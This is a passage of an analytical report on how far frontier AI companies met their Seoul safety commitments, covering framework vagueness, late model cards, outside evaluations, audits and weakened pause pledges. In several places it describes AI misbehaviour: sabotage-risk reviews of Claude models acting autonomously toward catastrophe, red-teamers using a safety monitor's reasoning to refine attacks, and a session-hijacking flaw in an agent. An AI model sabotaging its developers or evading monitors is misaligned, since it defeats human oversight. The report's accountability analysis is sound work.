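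The same happens with security. METR counts xAI among the companies that promise to protect model weights, because xAI says its standards are sufficient to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state. SaferAI gave xAI 0% for defining its security measures. xAI does not list the measures that would achieve this protection, so outsiders have little to examine before a theft occurs.

### Where companies keep their discretion

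Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use words such as "may" and "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing. Such wording is the most visible way to give a company discretion, but a framework can give it just as much without those words.

A framework can be precise about who decides whether to proceed with a model but vague about how they decide. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, one of the better results in the study. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk or act without the group's participation. In the framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Outsiders therefore know who is responsible for a decision,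 which has some value, but they cannot predict what it will be.

Some companies measure a model's danger against what competitors have already released. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own model had not reached the threshold. Google DeepMind also compares its models with widely available ones. One argument for such comparisons is that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned.

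Measuring risk in this way makes each company's standard depend on the others'. If one company lowers its safeguards, the baseline falls for every company that uses this measure, and they can lower theirs too without breaching their frameworks. To predict Meta's behaviour, an outsider would first have to predict what its competitors would release.

Companies can also promise to work out their safeguards later. This is most common for loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts in ways its developers cannot stop or correct. The median score for measures against it was 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching possible approaches. No proven set of safeguards exists, so neither company could reasonably have listed one, but both could at least have set dates or research milestones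 that let outsiders see whether the work was on schedule.

Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for describing how the company would search for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. This gap is harder to excuse as caution about the science, because a company can look for unfamiliar risks without knowing what it will find. Researchers already have methods for this, such as letting testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers.

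Every company scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance. Most referred to "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without defining either term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The report is not fully independent of the scoring study, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI contributed to both, but anyone can check the frameworks for numerical limits.

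### How the scores relate to the Seoul promise

SaferAI's percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. The Seoul text does not include a numerical risk tolerance, a chief risk officer or a committee of the board, all of which earn marks in the study. The promise to halt counts for only about 3% of the total. A company could meet undertakings II to IV in full and still lose many marks.

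Some of the criteria are close to what the companies promised, and the frameworks scored only slightly better on these than overall. In the revised version, the median mark was 25% and the best was 50% on each of three criteria: describing capability thresholds in words, specifying safeguards on deployed models, and the policy on pausing. On SaferAI's scale, these marks mean that the typical framework addressed each subject in little detail and the best still had important gaps. The frameworks did better on specifying security measures, with a median of 37.5% and a best mark of 90%.

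Whether such vagueness is a failing depends partly on what frameworks are for. In the revised version, Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes. One is to help a company develop its own methods. Loose wording is useful here because the company can change course as it learns. The other is to let outsiders hold the company to account, which loose wording seriously undermines. They do not say which purpose should prevail, but they find that current frameworks suit the first better.

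Under the Seoul text, companies may revise their approaches but are expected to set thresholds that someone could check. If a promise is vague, a company can change what it does without changing its wording, and so avoid the duty to explain revisions.

California has since passed SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A measurable threshold is easier for the state to enforce than a promise to act "as appropriate", so companies that made precise commitments are more exposed to fines. The law may therefore favor companies that promised less, unless it also sets a minimum standard of detail.

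## What companies disclose and who can check it

A framework describes what a company plans to do. To learn whether the company did it, outsiders need either information from the company or an independent party with access to its inner workings. People often group the three different activities involved under the word "transparency".

Suppose a framework requires a company to test, before release, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Disclosure means the company publishes the results. In a third-party evaluation, an outsider such as a government institute runs its own tests on the model. In an external audit, an outsider goes through the company's records to see whether it ran the tests on time and acted on the results. Evaluations and audits check different things, because a model can do well in an outside evaluation even though its developer skipped half of its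 own procedure, and a developer can follow its procedure exactly but use tests too weak to find anything.

| | What outsiders learn | Where the Seoul text covers it | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the company reports about its models and safeguards | VII and the best-practice list | Public reporting, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, and no date |
| Third-party evaluation | What somebody else found when testing the model | I, VIII and the best-practice list | External red-teaming; considering other outside results "as appropriate"; explaining outsiders' role, "if at all" |
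| External audit | Whether the company followed its framework | VIII | Only an explanation of whether and how outsiders assess this |

### Two indexes of disclosure

The broadest measure of what AI companies make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), released that December, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers gathered public information themselves.

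The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so most of that gain was lost.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the indicators changed for the first time in 2025, and the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy. The group of companies also changed, and only nine were scored in both years. Companies had also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. That probably lowered the scores too, because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

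Eight of the thirteen companies are Seoul signatories. Six of those eight scored lower than in 2024: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The stricter indicators could easily explain the small drops, but less easily those at Mistral and Meta. Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report, which may have lowered its score.

These totals are a poor guide to whether a company kept its Seoul promise. Many of the indicators concern training data, computing power, energy use and economic effects, and the Seoul promise doesn't include reporting on those subjects. IBM got the best score in the index's history even though METR's list included no IBM framework for severe risks, while xAI, which had a framework on the list, tied for last.

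On safety tests, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose a wide range of evaluations of their main models, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers.

Companies disclose even less about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing software with little supervision. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers thirty of them, using information available up to the end of that year. The University of Cambridge's summary of the index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the thirty agents and no data from third-party testing for 23. The researchers considered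 thirteen agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that developers who cite their tests of the underlying language model are overlooking much of the risk, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its planning, memory and tools. A browser agent, for example, can buy things or open somebody's email, which the same model can't do when it only answers questions. In the wording that AGORA archived, the Seoul commitments apply to "models and systems", so a signatory can't easily argue that they exclude its most capable agents.

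Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from Seoul signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), which deserve some credit for this. Many of the other agents come from developers that never made the Seoul promise, so the index's headline figures are a poor measure of how many signatories broke it. The university published the results on 20 February 2026, the day before the Delhi summit ended, too late to influence much of the discussion there.

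### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July 2025 with an hour-long demonstration, which Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes. Elon Musk, the company's founder, told viewers that the model was at "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". xAI published no model card with it.

Eight days later, xAI had still not published a card and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, denied that xAI had done no safety testing and wrote that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Nobody outside xAI could answer those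 questions at the time.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. TIME magazine was still reporting on 29 August that the company had released no safety report for the model, so the card may have gone online later than its date suggests, or the magazine may have missed it.

The card contains information that people would have wanted on launch day. On a test of practical virology problems, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the web version, while human experts scored 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 47% through the developer interface and 44% in the web version, against 38.4% for human experts. xAI removed the safeguards for these tests to measure what the model knew. It pointed out that such knowledge does not necessarily mean more risk, and it had added filters to block detailed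 help with biological and chemical weapons.

xAI ran its evaluations on the versions "now available" to customers in August. The card therefore doesn't establish whether the same filters were working on 9 July, when the public first got access to a model that could outscore virologists on a virology test. If they were, xAI could have reassured people by saying so at the launch. If they were not, it released the model before its safeguards were ready.

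Grok 4 was dishonest 43% of the time on the MASK benchmark, below the 50% limit in xAI's framework. But the final framework and the card have the same date, so readers can't tell from them whether xAI chose the limit before or after it knew the result. The framework's other numerical rule covers restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI gave no separate figure for those subjects, reporting only that Grok 4 answered almost none of a much broader set of harmful requests.

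xAI said that "third-party testing" showed Grok 4 was still worse at hacking than a human professional, but it did not name the testers or say what access they had.

Whether xAI broke its Seoul promise depends on how much timing matters. Undertaking I requires a risk assessment before deployment, and xAI met that requirement if Hendrycks was right about the tests. The promise to report capabilities and limits publicly sets no deadline, so a card published six weeks late still satisfies the wording. That reading seems too generous, since public reporting is of little use after millions of people may already have used the model. At best xAI kept the promise late, and its reference to anonymous testers hardly explains how outsiders were involved.

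### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case attracted more political attention, partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google makes experimental releases to collect feedback and publishes a card when a model goes into full production. Doshi added that Google had already run safety tests.

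Google had opened the model to all its free users only days earlier, and TIME put their number in the hundreds of millions. This explanation is less convincing for a release of that size than it might have been for a trial with a few thousand users. Fortune (2025) reported the missing card on 9 April and considered it a breach of Google's earlier promises, including those made at the White House in 2023.

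Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was short (six pages according to Fortune, eight according to TIME) and had only a brief section on safety. A 17-page update on 28 April gave details of specific evaluations. Google reported that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not yet to a level Google considered dangerous. The update also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any.

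On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and the group's website now lists 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) calls the release a "troubling breach of trust" and relies mainly on undertaking VIII. The signatories asked Google to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

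Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's statement that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI had received the model only after its public release.

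| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| First model card | 16 April (22 days later) | Dated 20 August (42 days later) |
| Detailed safety results | 28 April (34 days later) | In the same card |
| First mention of outside testers in a card | 28 April | In the same card |
| Names of outside testers | 29 August, in a statement to the press | Not in the card |

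In its background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of undertaking I by reporting its tests so late, and of explicitly breaking undertaking VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part.

The charge that Google broke undertaking I is weak. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. They only have to consider outside results "as appropriate", so Google did not break the promise by giving the model to the government institute after release. However, the institute's findings came too late to affect the decision to release.

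The charge under undertaking VIII is stronger. Even if the text requires only a general explanation of how Google works with outsiders, and not a list of names for every model, as Google could argue, the company still needed to give that explanation somewhere. Google DeepMind's framework mentions outside expertise only as something the company might use, and when Fortune asked in April about the government institute, Google did not answer. It supplied most of the missing information five months after the release, once parliamentarians had complained. Like xAI, Google kept its promise late at best.

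Other companies also published safety reports late or with little detail. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's first model card. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, acknowledged that his group had focused on Google because the company was nearby, and that it was also concerned about other apparent violations.

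OpenAI also decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That argument fits the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, since OpenAI's own reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Google could not have made the same argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had advertised that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins".

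The parliamentarians' demands would have made such disputes easier to settle. But the demands concern public releases. Even if a company published its report on release day, outsiders would have no report during the months before, when the company may be using the model internally.

### What the frameworks promise about outside checks

The two cases depended on what companies chose to tell the public. An outside check reduces that dependence, at least if the company has promised to allow one and accept the result. Stelling and colleagues included several criteria on outside checks when they scored the twelve published frameworks. The scores measure written promises and don't show which checks took place.

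| What the framework should promise | Highest mark | Other marks |
|---|---|---|
| External audit or review | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% each |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, the other seven 0% |
| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify that security is sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other company describes a substantive process |
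| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% | Anthropic 10% |
| Outside evaluators can report without interference | None | All twelve 0% |

G42 promised an annual external audit of its compliance with its framework. This is the clearest such promise any signatory has made, though SaferAI, which gave it the 90% score, also helped write the framework. The promise goes well beyond the Seoul text, because Undertaking VIII does not require companies to promise an audit.

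Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had received a report on a model's capabilities before approving its release, but would not assess whether the report was good or the decision sensible. A company could therefore keep underestimating the risk and still pass every year. The review is still useful because a company that skips its own steps under commercial pressure would have to explain why.

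OpenAI's promise has a different scope. Outsiders check its security controls and try to break its safeguards, but nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether it follows the framework as a whole. Its 50% score is for tests of particular defences, which are valuable but would not reveal, for example, that managers had overridden the company's safety advisers.

The seven companies that scored 0% for internal audit are Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and OpenAI. An internal audit team works for the company but is separate from the people whose decisions it examines. Large listed companies such as Amazon and Meta have internal auditors for their accounts, so they know how to set up such a team. They may also use these auditors for AI safety, but they don't promise to in their frameworks.

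The zeros for non-interference are the most worrying marks in the table. No framework includes a promise that outside evaluators may write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. This doesn't mean any company has suppressed a report. But a company usually decides who gets early access to a model, and an evaluator who embarrasses it may not get access to the next model. Without a written promise, readers of a favourable report can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published.

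### What outside evaluators could see by the Delhi summit

By February 2026, government institutes had sometimes received much deeper access than the public, at least at OpenAI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI gave it versions of the models trained to help without refusing, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. With that reasoning, testers can see why an attack got through and try a better one.

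The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and in response OpenAI changed its product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

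These are good examples of what the first undertaking was meant to encourage, but they were not typical. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Under such conditions, a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The EU's Code of Practice may not solve the problem by itself, because it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The think tank IAPS likewise argues, in *Evaluation Awareness*, that CAISI, METR and Apollo Research lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

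Access also varied by company and model. OpenAI let the UK institute examine the inner workings of its safeguards, while Google gave the same institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release. Both arrangements were compatible with the Seoul text.

Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The rest came from a small, recurring group of organisations, some of which receive money from the developers they evaluate. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they work under professional rules and can face penalties for a dishonest report. The paper covers only disclosed funding, so there may be other financial ties.

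### How companies respond to outside findings

An outside test makes a model safer only if the company acts on the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out how often companies do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

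Among these, the researchers found 211 negative results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding.

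Companies may well have fixed some of these problems without announcing it or crediting the people who found them. They can have good reasons for this, since a detailed account of a security fix may help attackers. The true share of neglected findings is therefore probably below 86%, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. That uncertainty is a problem under the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to consider outside results where appropriate and to be publicly transparent about how they assess risks. If companies fix problems silently, outsiders can't tell whether they are taking the findings seriously or ignoring them.

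Governments did little to make up for this. The study found that 40 of the 211 findings had been taken up in policy in some form, but only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In the examples from Burges Salmon, OpenAI repaired its products quickly, but the Seoul text did not require it to do so or to tell anyone.

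### What improved during 2026

The clearest progress was in outside review of companies' arguments about risk, and most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic. In October 2025, METR reviewed a first pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts and interviewed key employees. It also saw non-public evidence, including a draft internal review by an Anthropic team that tests the company's safety arguments.

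METR did this twice more in the first half of 2026. In March it published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to unredacted text. METR found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but that more analysis would have helped in places. It also described the redactions in the public version, giving readers an outside account of what Anthropic left out.

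The May review was more critical. METR examined the section on models that automate research and development in a Risk Report that Anthropic had published in February under the third version of its framework. Anthropic expects to repeat the report every three to six months. It had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

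METR was able to publish these objections even though Anthropic, like every other company, had scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside findings. It is encouraging that Anthropic's practice in this case was better than its written commitments. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, which would be the kind of visible response the Belfer researchers seldom found.

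METR assessed whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound. The reviews were not external audits, which would have checked whether the company had followed its framework. METR's task was in a way harder, and it covered the substantive questions that Anthropic had excluded from its promised annual review. But a company could publish a well-argued risk report and still ignore its own procedures.

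The reviews also lagged behind new models. METR noted in May that its conclusions applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger one. And the reviews depended on someone requesting them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but did not, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the Trust should request one next time.

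xAI improved in a more basic way by continuing to publish model cards. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, it described how it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, which makes the two models easier to compare. The gain may be fragile. In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that its primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, so that customers would know where it was most useful. The Seoul text does ask companies to report capabilities and limits, but a card written mainly to help customers choose a product may not give much space to its dangers.

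Preparation for audits also increased. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that aims to make audits of frontier AI companies normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper published that month by researchers from SaferAI, Stanford, Epoch AI and many other institutions, argues for such audits on the grounds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are true, and that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

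AVERI planned to run pilot audits but did not intend to become the industry's main auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the pilots would take the practice "from 0 to 1", which suggests how little auditing existed at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage expected some of the demand for audits to come from business. Insurers could refuse to cover unaudited AI companies, and investors might want an audit before committing billions of dollars. One specialised insurer had already donated to AVERI. If insurers or investors required audits, companies would have a financial reason to be audited, which the Seoul commitments did not give them.

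OpenAI published guidance on outside testing in May, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It pointed out that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer. That approach can miss what a model does as an agent, the same gap that the AI Agent Index had found in companies' disclosures. By September independent auditors were emerging, but AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

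Completed audits were much rarer than plans for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but finds that the leading companies' fuller frameworks still sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports remain the closest well-documented example of such an audit. In early December 2026, leading American developers were still agreeing to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

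## Promises weakened after publication

An auditor who checks a company against its current framework will find no violation if the company has already rewritten the clause it would have broken. Whether the company kept its promises therefore depends partly on which version of the framework the auditor uses.

A company breaks a commitment when it acts against the wording in force at the time. It revises a commitment when it replaces that wording, and outsiders then have to judge the company by the new text. It makes a commitment conditional on competitors when the text lets it weaken or skip a safeguard because a rival lacks one. A revision can introduce such a condition. The Seoul text, as AGORA archived it, permits revisions if the company publishes its reasons, and does not mention competitors.

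Anthropic has both broken a promise and weakened one. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. That broke the policy, though the delay was trivial and Anthropic judged the risk minimal. The company then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing, so a four-month gap that would have broken the old policy complies with the new one.

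In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, narrowed the security part of ASL-3, the company's package of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The defences no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic argued that this added little risk because few employees could steal a model. It first put ASL-3 into effect that month.

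Anthropic broadened the condition about competitors in stages. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk. The narrow exception was in force when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, but the broad one had replaced it by the Paris deadline.

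### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026, three days after the Delhi summit ended. Version 2.2, which contained Anthropic's promise to pause, was in force throughout the summit.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Carry out the company's own plan and recommend stronger safeguards to the whole industry |
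| ASL-3 safeguards not ready in time | Use equally good interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of models at least as capable | No equivalent rule |
| Model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the company has reduced the risk from misaligned goals to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states | Security of that kind is a recommendation to the industry |
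| Rivals without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements | Anthropic does not commit to the stronger safeguards in the first place |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, a close race in which one competitor is careless or merely secretive.

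Williams and Freund point out that the old exception already made every commitment conditional in principle. Version 2.2 started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not keep up, whereas version 3.0 starts with weaker ones that Anthropic will strengthen only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. In that situation, a company would have had to pause under version 2.2 but may continue under version 3.0.

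In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
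- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher security standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest of them "currently not possible".

It could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The ambiguity is real, and it makes the timing of the change awkward. On 10 February, two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed the threshold. The practical loss was modest, since ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its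 models. But the policy now requires Anthropic to assess the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, rather than explain how it has brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it added regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. In April it clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks fit, though any company can do this. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, effective 8 July.

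Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but became more positive after studying it closely. They prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, though it also suggests that the old promise was not credible. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

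### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version added an exception that allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

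This is stricter than Google's clause because it requires a specific event and sets a minimum, but the most careless developer determines how high that minimum is.

In May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols. By the Paris deadline, its framework included a clause that allowed it to do less if other companies had not adopted similar protocols, even if no rival had released anything dangerous. Google argued that some safeguards need the whole industry. That explains why it wants others to join, but it is a weaker reason for doing less until they do.

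In 2026 companies began to discuss pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such proposal depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause. In Seoul, by contrast, each company had promised to stop according to its own thresholds.

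### xAI's draft and final framework

xAI's final framework of August 2025 appears to have left out thresholds from the February draft that Grok 4 would have exceeded. The two numerical rules in the final text do not limit what a model knows. A model that outscored virologists, as Grok 4 had, could satisfy both as long as it was honest often enough and usually refused to share the dangerous parts.

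xAI came closest to giving a reason in Grok 4's model card, where it remarked that such knowledge need not mean more risk. This view is defensible because filters can stop a knowledgeable model from helping an attacker, but it would be more convincing if xAI had explained it before the model's scores were known. Filters also do nothing once somebody has stolen the model or bypassed them, which is why other companies set thresholds for what a model can do.

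The tentative draft had not made a commitment, so dropping the thresholds would not have broken one. METR's comparisons would not have shown the change either, because METR credited both texts with capability thresholds without measuring how demanding they were.

### What SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute found

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI concluded that some commitments "appear to have weakened over time, without clear justification". They examined revisions that made commitments less specific or weaker, and how those revisions affected the companies' scores. They argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standards. This matters because the Seoul promise sets only one condition on revisions, that companies publish their reasons.

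Anthropic met that condition better than most by publishing a long explanation with version 3.0. But in the policy's change log, it described the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to the announcement for details, whereas it had listed the much smaller changes of 2024 and 2025 one by one.

The Future of Life Institute went further in July 2026, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, and that some cited conditions about competitors. One reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. Another judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In its advice to individual companies, the institute told only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing.

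Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the review panel, made the strongest charge, writing that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy allows something like this, because the company could publish a report that calls the risk high and continue anyway, but allowing such a release is different from planning one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Readers can check the finding on Anthropic against the published versions of its policy without relying on the panel. "Voided" seems too strong for Google DeepMind, whose 2024 text already offered an alternative to halting.

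### Whether the revisions breach the Seoul commitments

The argument that they do has four premises.

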